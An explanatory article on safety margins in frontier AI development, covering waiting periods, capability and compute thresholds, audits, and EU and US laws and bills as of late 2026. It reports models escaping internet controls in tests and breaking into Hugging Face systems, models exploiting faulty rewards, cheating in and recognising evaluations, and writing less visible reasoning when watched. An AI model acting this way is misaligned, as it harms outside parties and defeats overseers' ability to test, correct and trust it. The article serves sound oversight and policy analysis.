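# Mandated safety margins in AI development and whether audits can verify them

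## What is a safety margin in AI development?

A safety margin in AI development is the gap a rule requires a developer to keep between what it does and the point where harm becomes likely. One rule might require a minimum number of days of testing before anyone deploys a new model. Another might require the developer to stop and add protections when a model reaches a test score well below the one that would indicate real danger. Such rules can come from a law or from a developer's own policy. They mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, because a developer often learns what such a model can do only after building it.

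The idea of a safety margin comes from engineering. Suppose engineers calculate that a bridge would collapse under 100 tonnes and post a weight limit of 40. The ratio, 2.5, is the factor of safety. The 60 tonnes in between allow for an overloaded lorry, a rusted joint or a mistake in the calculation. Engineers also distinguish the factor that a building code requires from the factor that a finished structure has, which can fall as the steel ages. In AI, the wait that a rule requires can likewise differ from the wait that takes place.

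The comparison with engineering is limited because an engineer can load a steel beam until it breaks and record the load, but AI developers have no equivalent figure for a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that both AI companies and outside evaluators describe the science of testing as far from able to guarantee that models behave as people intend. A safety margin for AI therefore has to allow for uncertainty about both where the danger starts and how close a model is to it.

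### Time, capability and computing power

The simplest margin is a waiting period, a minimum number of days before a developer may put a new model to a stated use. It gives testers time to find faults and the developer time to fix them. The evaluation window, the days when testers have access to the model, can be much shorter. A company could observe a 60-day waiting period but give testers access only in the last week. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before public release, but SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

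A capability margin is the gap between the ability that triggers a developer's precautions and the ability that would be dangerous. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to produce a biological weapon. It then chooses an easier task that a model would manage earlier, and treats success at that task as the signal to tighten security, add safeguards or stop. Developers publish these plans in safety frameworks, which state which risks they test for and what they will do at which result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting a model's deployment and seven gave conditions for halting its development. The first framework, which Anthropic published in 2023, promised more. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic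 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company committed to defining "warning sign evaluations" for the next level of risk before training models at the level below.

An alarm of this kind does not go off if the model performs below its real ability in the test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to recognise when they are in one (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

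The margin in computing power limits how much further a model can be trained between tests. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make a model, and a developer can measure it during training. If a rule requires new tests each time training compute doubles, no model can get more than one doubling past its last test. This is useful because more compute generally produces a more capable model, but the relation is loose, and a better training method can raise capability without extra compute. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes other triggers that would cover part of this gap. Testers would return when a model beats the previous best result on general benchmarks, during training or after deployment, and when the developer significantly changes a deployed system, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

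Capability and compute margins depend on each other. If the alarm threshold is only slightly below the dangerous level, a model can go from safe to dangerous between tests. The less often a developer tests, the further below the dangerous level it needs to set the threshold.

### From training to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text and other data. In post-training, which follows, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, then gives it tasks in simulated environments and rewards success, a method called reinforcement learning. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at a given moment.

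Developers often correct problems partway through training. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes how they do this. If a model starts to exploit a faulty reward, for example, the developer can fix the reward, return to a checkpoint from before the exploitation began and resume training from there. The developer can also continue without rolling back and add new training data meant to overwrite the behaviour.

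Developers test a model throughout its development, most heavily at the last checkpoints. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the work to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before the decision on release. Developers then usually deploy the model internally before releasing it externally. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model for work other than testing it, such as writing software. External release gives customers and the public access, but some models are never released externally.

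A margin can apply at any step of this sequence. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed several steps, though no rule required it to. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security guardrails. It had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. A separate 14-day wait applies only to internal use for research on future models.

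How much a safety margin delays a release depends on when in development it is applied. Apollo Research points out that each day spent testing the final or near-final checkpoint delays the release by a day. Assessors can examine earlier checkpoints while training continues, without delaying the release. Secrecy is the obstacle to this, because examining a training run closely exposes data and methods that competitors would like to have.

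### Why use inside the company matters

A safety margin just before release rests on the assumption that a model does no harm until the public can use it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, rejects that assumption. He wrote in a post that Axios quoted that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo's main evidence is an incident at OpenAI.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, several OpenAI models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a highly capable research model kept for internal use, which, like the others, was running with reduced safeguards.

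A rule about the days before release would not have applied to a model that OpenAI kept inside the company. Apollo Research claims more broadly that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* supports this, reporting that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the meantime.

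Outsiders with access to the earlier checkpoints might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's staff had more access than any outsider and did not stop it, so earlier testing would have needed a duty to halt when a warning appeared. A waiting period before internal deployment would not have helped either, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. Apollo Research also has an interest in earlier testing, because it intends to assess training runs itself. It says it is very uncertain whether scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, is much easier to detect during training than at the end, but argues that even a plausible chance of this justifies testing during training.

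Internal deployment also matters because developers now use existing models to help build new ones. Anthropic reports that Claude, its family of models, writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems. An undetected fault in such a model could spread into the software that trains and monitors its successor before any customer has used either model. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might more easily lose control of them. The company already treats internal use as a separate category in its promise to preserve the weights of all publicly released models and all models "deployed for significant internal use".

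However, internal use can also help developers find failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built for long-running tasks and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, added monitoring and then restored limited use. A ban on all internal use would have postponed that discovery. A rule that allows limited, closely watched use and holds back the rest would keep most of the benefit, provided that somebody can distinguish the two kinds of use.

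### Three checks that people confuse

The words "evaluation" and "audit" cover several different activities. The first is testing the model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that one of METR's two assignments inside OpenAI will be of this type. METR will choose what to investigate and will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.

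A compliance review checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. Reviewers mainly examine dates, records and decisions, and may hardly look at the model itself. In ten of the twelve frameworks METR compared, the company says it intends to set up some oversight of how it carries out its policy. Test results cannot replace a compliance review, because a company that skips half its procedure may still have a harmless model by luck. A company may also follow every step and release a dangerous model.

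That second possibility requires judging whether the procedure is good enough. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will do this at OpenAI by examining whether the company's safety evaluations after training are sufficient. In 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide that a model is ready for release, according to Infobae. METR's other assignment, whose scope was still under discussion, requires a similar judgement because it involves assessing whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise dangerous behaviour.

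A case from 2025 shows that complying with a safety framework is different from having adequate protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its protections without publishing the detailed warning sign evaluations for the fourth level that its 2023 framework had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that the current version defines capability thresholds for the fourth level. A reviewer who checked the company against the version in force could have found no breach on this point, but would not have learned whether the revision had weakened the protection.

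Auditing a 14-day waiting period can involve three separate tasks: testing the model to learn something about how dangerous it is, checking whether the company waited, and judging whether 14 days are enough.

### What an auditor can see

How well an auditor can do any of this depends on access, which comes in roughly three levels. At the lowest level, the auditor has only public material: the safety framework, news reports, company statements and the system card, a document that developers often publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers the model's capabilities and a wide range of safety tests. Even a long system card may give few details about how the company reached its results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

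At the next level, the company supplies unpublished documents, such as internal test reports, logs of who used a model, and minutes of decisions. Apollo Research proposes, for example, that the developer log each intervention during a training run and what prompted it, then give the log to outside reviewers, with parts blacked out if necessary. Reviewers then learn far more than the public does, but they still work from records that the company wrote and selected. The hardest thing for them to establish is that those records are complete.

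The highest level is work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, under agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026, assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. This level also includes embedded evaluators, whose access is close to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted in October that the companies being examined still had considerable control over what such outsiders could see. A company's own teams will also still know its systems better than any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges this advantage and values outside assessors for their independence and specialised knowledge.

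Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and announces on 20 March that nobody used it for AI research during the first 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a wait of this length, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days its chief executive recommends. An outsider who reads the announcement has only the company's word. An outsider who also has the usage log can see that the first entry dates from 16 March, but cannot see whether another team ran the model on machines the log does not cover. An assessor inside the company can inspect those machines and question the team, as far as the company allows.

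The company might also be honestly mistaken when it says its model stood idle for 14 days. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed the July incident from OpenAI's own presentation. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Before then, OpenAI could have denied any part in the attack in good faith.

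## Which margins do laws and proposals require?

No law in force appears to set a minimum number of days between training a model and using it. The enacted laws in Europe and the United States largely let developers decide the size of the margin. The texts that specify a number of days are voluntary standards, company proposals and bills. Proposals multiplied in late 2026. Between 10 November and 4 December, members of Congress proposed a 30-day government review, a licensing regime and a power to make developers limit how fast their models improve. In the same weeks, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

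### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Providers can meet their duties by following a Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the Code's provisions on testing and safeguards. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

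Measure 4.1 of the Code explicitly requires a "safety margin". Signatories define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and then decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. In deciding, they must allow for the possibility that the model's abilities will grow after the assessment, that the tests understated them, or that the safeguards will fail. The measure does not specify the size of the margin. Each signatory sets its own criteria and justifies them in its safety framework.

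The Code also lets providers decide how often to test during development. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. One provider might test each time compute doubles and another each time it grows tenfold, provided each could justify its choice. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

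Appendix 3.4 comes closest to setting a duration, treating at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. This is guidance on how much time testers need, and a provider could argue that a particular test needs less. The chapter's deadline for paperwork is firmer. A provider must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

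The two-week deadline applies to confirming the framework and does not require a company to hold a finished model for two weeks before release. Suppose a company finishes training on 1 March and releases the model in Europe on 20 March. It meets the deadline if it confirmed its framework by 6 March, even if testers first saw the finished model on 15 March. The testers would have had fewer than 20 business days, however, unless they had started on earlier checkpoints.

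Signatories report their measures to the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter doubted that the office had enough staff and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or hires many more staff, officials will have less time to check each provider's margin.

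### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups the three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that violates its own framework, but each developer decides what to commit to. If its framework provides for 30 days of testing, stopping after 20 breaks the law. If the framework sets no testing period, the developer can release a model as soon as it has completed the steps in the framework. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

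A company might respond by promising less in the document that binds it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its existing safety policy. He concludes that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and another "for real". Having two documents does not prove that the legal one is weaker, and a company may have good reasons to keep its legal duties separate from plans it expects to revise. But a reviewer who checks compliance with SB 53 has to use the legal document, even if the other one promises more.

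New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can deter a company from breaking its framework, but it will often come too late to stop a given release. If a company cuts a testing period short in February and the auditor arrives in November, customers may already have been using the model for nine months.

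Two other California measures, as introduced in 2025, dealt with who may do the checking and did not set the length of any wait. SB 813 provided for private bodies that would certify models, and AB 1405 for a state register of AI auditors. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that on 18 November the state published recommendations for broader legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

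### Voluntary standards and White House agreements

The AEF-1 standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. Its period of 20 business days matches the guidance in the European code. An evaluator can cite the standard when negotiating with a developer, but cannot use it to compel access.

The federal government has relied on voluntary access too. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models early. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer shared a model with other trusted partners. The administration reportedly cut that period from 90 days. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

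The framework's period is "up to" thirty days, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the framework. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, but has no legal force. The White House's Super Intelligence Force nevertheless gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

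A Senate bill would require a licence for each advanced model, which the same article describes as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. If that is right, government approval already matters more in practice than the June order suggests. Informal approval can delay a dangerous model, but developers have no published test to meet and no limit on how long officials may take, and outsiders have nothing to check the decision against.

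### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

Both companies published plans for federal legislation in June 2026. Under OpenAI's blueprint, an evaluator would assess a model but could not block its release, and the developer could release the model if the evaluator missed its deadline. The deadline protects developers from an evaluator that stalls, but it also means the margin could lapse because an evaluator has too few staff to finish on time.

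The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for specifying preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing. Developers would gain relief from state rules early, while policymakers would have to do much of the work needed to make the federal rules function.

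Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed a testing regime patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, which would let the government block a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. It opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its framework.

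By early November Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The June framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion.

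Commerce could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term threat of either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

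The draft lets the developer go ahead unless the government can persuade a judge that the model is dangerous, whereas a waiting period keeps the model out of the stated use for a set number of days, whether or not anyone has found a danger. The difference matters most for a new model, because testers may not yet know enough about it to make a case in court.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November as an early outline of legislation, Amodei (2026) proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh knows of no earlier proposal for such a legal limit from the head of a frontier company. The outline's other four principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing,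 embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole.

The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about the essay, adds that a qualified agency could extend it. The outline would also apply margins earlier in development than most existing rules do, by requiring companies to assess risks before they start training a frontier model or deploying it internally. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release. The fifth principle adds capability thresholds, which would stop a developer from training or deploying a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

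Amodei argues for putting this into law partly because of competition. He says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. A legal requirement would make its American rivals wait too. It would not bind Chinese developers, who he estimates are six to twelve months behind, and he wants tighter export controls alongside it. Anthropic's own 14-day wait does not show whether a longer one is workable, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments that it may not keep.

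Critics attacked the outline from opposite sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, wrote that Amodei had considered how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also argued that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would protect those laboratories from competition. Anthropic's November draft would partly answer his first objection by leaving the decision to a judge. His second objection is weaker against a rule that applies only to companies at or near the frontier, since smaller competitors would not have to wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports the opposite complaint, that a delay would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

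Anthropic's two autumn proposals are hard to reconcile on state law. The draft bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei writes in his essay that federal law should set minimum standards that states can exceed. Under the draft's approach, a state might be unable to require a longer period of outside evaluation.

### Bills in Congress

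Of the bills, the American AI Security Act has the clearest numerical requirement. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before first releasing it, or before deploying it after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, and a further 30 in some cases, to look for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations.

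A late government review favours the developer under the bill, as it does in OpenAI's blueprint. MeriTalk reports that the bill permits deployment if the review isn't finished in time. A developer could then deploy an unexamined model, so the protection would depend on whether the agency had enough staff. The review also seems to apply only when a model is about to reach users. The agency might never review a model that a company kept for its own research, like the one OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face break-in.

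Hashim and colleagues compare three broader bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would embed government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

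SAFE is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would allow CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, to require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. Such limits would be margins in capability or computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Having companies specify limits at CAISI's demand could help when methods change quickly, but no limit would exist until CAISI required one.

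The bills also differ on who should test. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. Gottheimer argues that such organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This argument is strongest for weapons, where the relevant knowledge is often classified, and weaker for a waiting period, because a reviewer doesn't need a clearance in weapons science to establish when a company first used a model.

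Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would address failures after they happen. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

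Congress is also divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft from September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect the public more strongly, and neither MONITOR nor SAFE would override state laws.

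None of these bills is likely to bind a developer soon. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. Even if SAFE became law in January 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028, though the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

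The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Margin or period | Who checks or can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | Safety margin of no fixed size; 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations | European AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In force | Whatever the developer's own framework provides | State attorney general can sue |
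| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developer's own framework | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Developer's own framework | Annual audits from 2028 |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | 20 business days or more for many evaluations | No enforcement |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Up to 30 days of government access | Federal agencies; no licensing power |
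| White House accord | Voluntary | No waiting period | External auditors hired by the companies |
| OpenAI blueprint | Company proposal | Deadline for the evaluator, after which the developer may ship | Evaluator cannot block |
| Anthropic draft bill | Private draft | Regular outside reviews | Commerce can ask a federal judge to block |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | 60 to 90 days before a model helps to improve its successor | Regulators could block training, deployment or release |
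| American AI Security Act | In House committees | 30-day review, with a possible 30 more | NSA; developer may deploy if the review is late |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs, which companies specify if CAISI requires it | Government evaluators; Commerce Secretary can block |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Approval before each release | Independent verifiers; federal regulator licenses |
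| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers; government can block |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | No waiting period; incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |

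## How large should a margin be?

The right size for a margin depends on its purpose. A two-week waiting period may give testers enough time to find faults that appear quickly. A waiting period that also has to slow the development of more powerful models probably needs to last longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes.

### How many days of testing are enough?

Testers can put an upper limit on how often a model fails, though they cannot prove that it never will. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If testers run the model on n independent tasks and see no failures, they can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at a higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would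 have been less than 5 percent.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, testers need 300,000 runs without a failure. At 20,000 runs a day, that takes 15 days, one day more than Anthropic's current wait. At the same pace, 60 days of clean runs would rule out a rate of 1 in 400,000. Even that rate could be too high for a model in heavy use, because a model performing ten million tasks a day would fail 25 times a day at that rate. If testers see exactly one failure, they need about 474,000 runs in total, or 24 days, to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

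For faults of this kind, the number of runs matters more than the number of days. A developer that doubles its testing capacity can finish the same number of runs in half the time, so a rule could require a number of clean runs instead of a fixed wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) notes that a wait can last a set number of calendar days or until the developer meets some condition. Requiring a number of clean runs would reward companies that invest in testing, but it would also tempt them to fill the quota with easy tasks.

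The 3/n rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times. If the model nearly always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the testers have in effect run 300 trials, not 300,000. If they see no failures, they can conclude only that the model fails in fewer than about 1 percent of scenarios.

Testing groups of AI agents raises a similar problem, because each trial uses many copies of the model. If a fault appears only when 1,000 agents work together, a laboratory that can run 20,000 agents a day can complete 20 trials a day. After 15 days it has 300 trials, which again supports a limit of only about 1 percent.

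Some faults also take time to develop, and extra machines do not help find them sooner. If a failure appears only after a model has worked continuously for ten days, 10,000 copies that run for nine days will not reveal it. In a 14-day wait, testers who start on the first day could see the failure on the tenth and have four days left to investigate, but checking a fix would take another ten-day run. The 20 business days in the European guidance would allow two such runs, with about eight calendar days between them for the repair.

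A wait should therefore be at least as long as the longest uninterrupted job the developer plans to give the model, plus time to respond to what testers find. A developer that does not want to wait that long could limit the jobs instead, for example by restarting the model every week until longer tests are complete. Under annawang's proposal, the wait would start at ten days and could gradually rise to 90, because more capable models show problems that are hard to find in short tests, including those with memory, long tasks and large groups of agents.

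Extra days of testing are less useful when a model can recognise a test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time. Suppose a model recognises the test in a random half of all runs and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other half are then evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so 300,000 clean runs count as 150,000 and the limit rises to 1 in 50,000. Testers could make up for this by testing for twice as long.

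However, a model is unlikely to recognise tests at random. A test of whether it will steal a password has to put a password within its reach, and that opportunity may reveal the test. If the model recognises every scenario in which it might misbehave, a 90-day test gives the same false reassurance as a 14-day one. Testers would need more realistic scenarios, or evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour in tests. One such source is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but 80,000 Hours reports that Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading. It also reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released the model anyway. A longer wait would have helped only if the testers had a better method to use in the extra time.

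### Setting the alarm level

A capability margin has to allow for how much a model could improve before the next test, and for how far the last test may have understated its ability. A simple formula combines the two:

alarm level = danger level ÷ (growth before the next test × factor for under-measurement)

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The length of task its models can complete doubles every four months (about 122 days), and the developer tests them every 60 days. Between two tests, that length can grow by a factor of 2^(60/122), or about 1.41. The developer also assumes that a model's real ability may be 1.5 times what the tests show. Dividing 16 by 1.41 × 1.5 gives an alarm level of about 7.6 hours. If a model scores above that, the developer has to act at once, because the model could pass 16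 hours by the next test.

The alarm level depends on how fast AI capabilities improve. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) gives a doubling time for these capabilities of seven months in software development and five months in cybersecurity. A single company can move faster than the general trend. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports that METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic and estimated on 5 November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR thought AI-assisted research probably explained most of the change, though the evidence was incomplete.

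The table shows the alarm level for the same 16-hour danger level and the same factor of 1.5.

| Capability doubles every | Test every 14 days | Test every 60 days | Test every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10.2 hours | 8.8 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 4 months | 9.8 hours | 7.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 2 months | 9.1 hours | 5.4 hours | 3.8 hours |

If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a developer that tested every 60 days would have to lower its alarm from 7.6 hours to 5.4, while one that tested every two weeks would hardly have to change it. Frequent testing therefore also protects against a wrong forecast of progress. The interval should include the time a developer needs to respond. If it tests every 60 days but takes another 30 to put new safeguards in place while training continues, it should use the 90-day column.

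Developers can set the same kind of margin in training compute, as Anthropic's 2023 framework did with tests at set intervals of compute and a buffer below the danger level. For example, a developer that tests after each fourfold increase in compute and allows a further factor of 1.5 for under-measurement needs a sixfold buffer. Its warning threshold must be low enough to catch a model trained with one sixth of the compute that would produce a dangerous one.

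The factor of 1.5 has the weakest support of the numbers in these examples, because it accounts for whatever the testers missed. Testers can reduce it by giving the model better tools and more attempts, and by training it on the type of task in the test. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared state an intention to avoid underestimating a model's full capabilities in testing, but a reviewer can't tell from this how large the remaining error is. A company could justify a figure by giving the same model to a second team and measuring how much further that team gets.

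The danger level can be just as hard to put into numbers. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, in the version METR examined, is the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company judges this by comparing what such people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they have funding and up to a year. That description cannot be divided by a factor such as 2.1, so the developer first has to find a measurable task that stands in for it, and the margin is only as good as the choice of task. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. The frameworks of xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely more on scores in quantitative tests, which fit the formula better but may be further from the harm itself.

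### How much would a waiting period slow progress?

Amodei compares his proposed wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from speeding out of control. In AI development, the reaction would be recursive self-improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities. It uses a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

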